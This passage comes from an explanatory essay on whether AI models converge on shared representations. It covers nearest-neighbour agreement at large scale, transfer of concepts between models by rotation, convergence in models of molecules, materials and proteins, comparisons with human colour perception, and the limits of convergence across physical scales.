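after putting both models on a common scale. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If one model puts a pair 10 percent further apart than the other does, the link counts for 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, for 0.39 when it is 0.1, and for almost nothing when it is 0.01. At those three settings, the average neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 percent of its value, and the improvement with ability faded as the test became stricter. These percentages are roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by 15 or 20 percent. The models' distances are clearly not the same, but for pairs that both models treat as neighbours, they don't seem to be wildly different either.

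### Fifteen million neighbours

All these comparisons used about a thousand items. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the nearest neighbours from an image model and a language model in much larger collections. There, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same make of car.

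The ten-neighbour score for images and text fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to choose from to 0.008 with 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues compared two vision models or two language models in the same way, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. The score for images and text held steady when they counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest ten. But 1 percent of 15 million is 150,000 items, and agreement about those means only that both models put an item in the same broad region. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so what Gröger and colleagues called local agreement is probably agreement about broad categories.

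The trend with ability also looks weaker in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues extended the trend line from the 2024 results to models that beat the best one in that study on at least one test. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' scores worse than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to ordinary language prediction.

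One possible explanation is that captions leave out too much. To check, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent when measured by RSA, which depends on the order of all the distances. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The RSA figure for photographs within a single category, such as one breed of dog, does not quite fit this conclusion, because it was 77 to 85 percent, higher than for the whole collection.

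### Moving a concept from one model to another

Models that disagree about fine details might still have categories that translate easily from one model to another. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this by intervening in the models. For each word, they found the direction in which changing a model's activations most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that would line up one model's directions with another's, fitting it on some words and testing it on others.

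In one test, researchers took the difference between the representations of "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text. They rotated it to fit Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and added it to that model's activations for a photograph of a dog. The model then answered that the picture showed an elephant. The researchers had fitted the rotation using 1,446 other words. Between language models, rotations achieved 92 percent of the steering effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew.

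This is better evidence of a shared organisation than a similarity score. A rotation preserves every angle, so it is far more restricted than the maps that can match a network to any algorithm, and this one had to work on new words. Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, which might explain its match with Llama. But Murphy and Brostow also used 19 image classifiers that had never received text. In these, rotated directions from a language model raised the score of the intended object above almost all the others. The classifiers had still learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named. The result therefore shows that the two kinds of model relate those categories in similar ways, but not that a model trained without the labels would form the same categories.

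### Models of molecules and materials

Categories like "dog" matter less in chemistry, where a model's predictions can be checked against calculated energies. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take a molecule as a string of characters recording which atoms are bonded, and others take the positions of the atoms in space. On small molecules, some pairs with one model of each kind had more similar representations than any pair of vision and language models in earlier work.

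Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of UMA Medium, the most accurate. The Platonic hypothesis would lead us to expect this, though similarity to one leading model is a weaker condition than similarity among all good models. MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were unlike those of other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry. A competing model did much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied set of molecules. One model is thin evidence, but it fits the idea that models can differ more in their representations when they only have to succeed on a narrow range of problems.

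Models with different architectures but the same training data had more similar representations than models with the same architecture and different data. But when the researchers gave materials models large molecules of a kind most of them had not trained on, nearly all the models predicted badly, and their representations contained almost the same limited information. Models can therefore have similar representations because they leave out the same information, so similarity is a sign of accuracy only if the models also predict well.

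### Comparisons with people

Models could also become more alike without becoming more like people, for instance by sharing the predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues found, which people can't see. Huh and colleagues report one direct comparison with human perception, in which they repeated part of a 2021 study that compared the distances between colour words in language models with a standard chart of how different the colours look to people. The two layouts were roughly the same, and in the original study larger models matched the chart better. Huh and colleagues also derived a similar layout from photographs alone, using how often colours occur near each other. They cite older work that found similarities between vision networks and brain activity, and between networks' measures of image similarity and people's judgments.

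Colour is a favourable case, because it has only three dimensions and people often write about it. The result makes it more plausible that a predictor would have something like our concept of orange. It is much weaker evidence about concepts such as "easy to understand", which depend partly on the thinker. Yudkowsky expects the largest differences in concepts of this kind. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the designers' choices, and systems built with other aims might not share it.

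### Shared data and different scales

People also supplied the data. Engineers designed cameras to suit human eyes, photographers chose what to photograph, and writers described the world in words they already shared. Combining all such collections would give a model broader data, but the data would still depend on human instruments and choices. The models may therefore be converging on the world as people record it. Similarly, the energies used to train the materials models in chemistry come from a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, so those models could converge on the approximation's errors as well as on facts about matter.

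The best reply is that representations also converge across very different kinds of data. Some protein models learn from the order of a protein's amino acids, and others from the positions of its atoms. Scientists obtain these two kinds of data with different instruments, and neither depends on everyday categories like "dog". Edamadaka and colleagues found that the two kinds of protein model matched nearly twice as closely as the best cases for small molecules. Some of the models had learned from both kinds of data, which probably made the match closer. As with the students' essays in Janssen's argument, the natural explanation is a common source. The obvious candidate is the protein itself, since the order of its amino acids largely determines its shape.

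This result is good evidence against the suggestion that the models have just copied the same human descriptions, but it doesn't establish that the relations they share belong to the world itself. Researchers know which items the relations connect, so the result is more informative than the bare structure in Newman's objection. But a learner with other senses or other tasks might relate the same proteins differently and still predict well. A similarity score can show only that the models tested relate the items tested in similar ways.

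More varied data might not lead to a single representation either, because physicists' theories do not all fit together smoothly. Ray optics treats light as travelling along lines and predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup. Wave optics predicts finite brightness there, with fine fringes beside the curve. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, the fringes become too fine to see and the brightness grows without limit, so the wave description never turns smoothly into the ray description at the curve. Similar difficulties arise between quantum and classical mechanics. A learner with data from every scale might therefore end up, as physicists have, with several descriptions that each work in their own area.

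A patchwork would not prevent convergence, since two learners could acquire the same patches. The patches are also related, since physicists can use wave optics to work out where ray optics fails. But if descriptions change this much between scales, similar representations of dogs and trucks are poor evidence that two models would represent electrons similarly.
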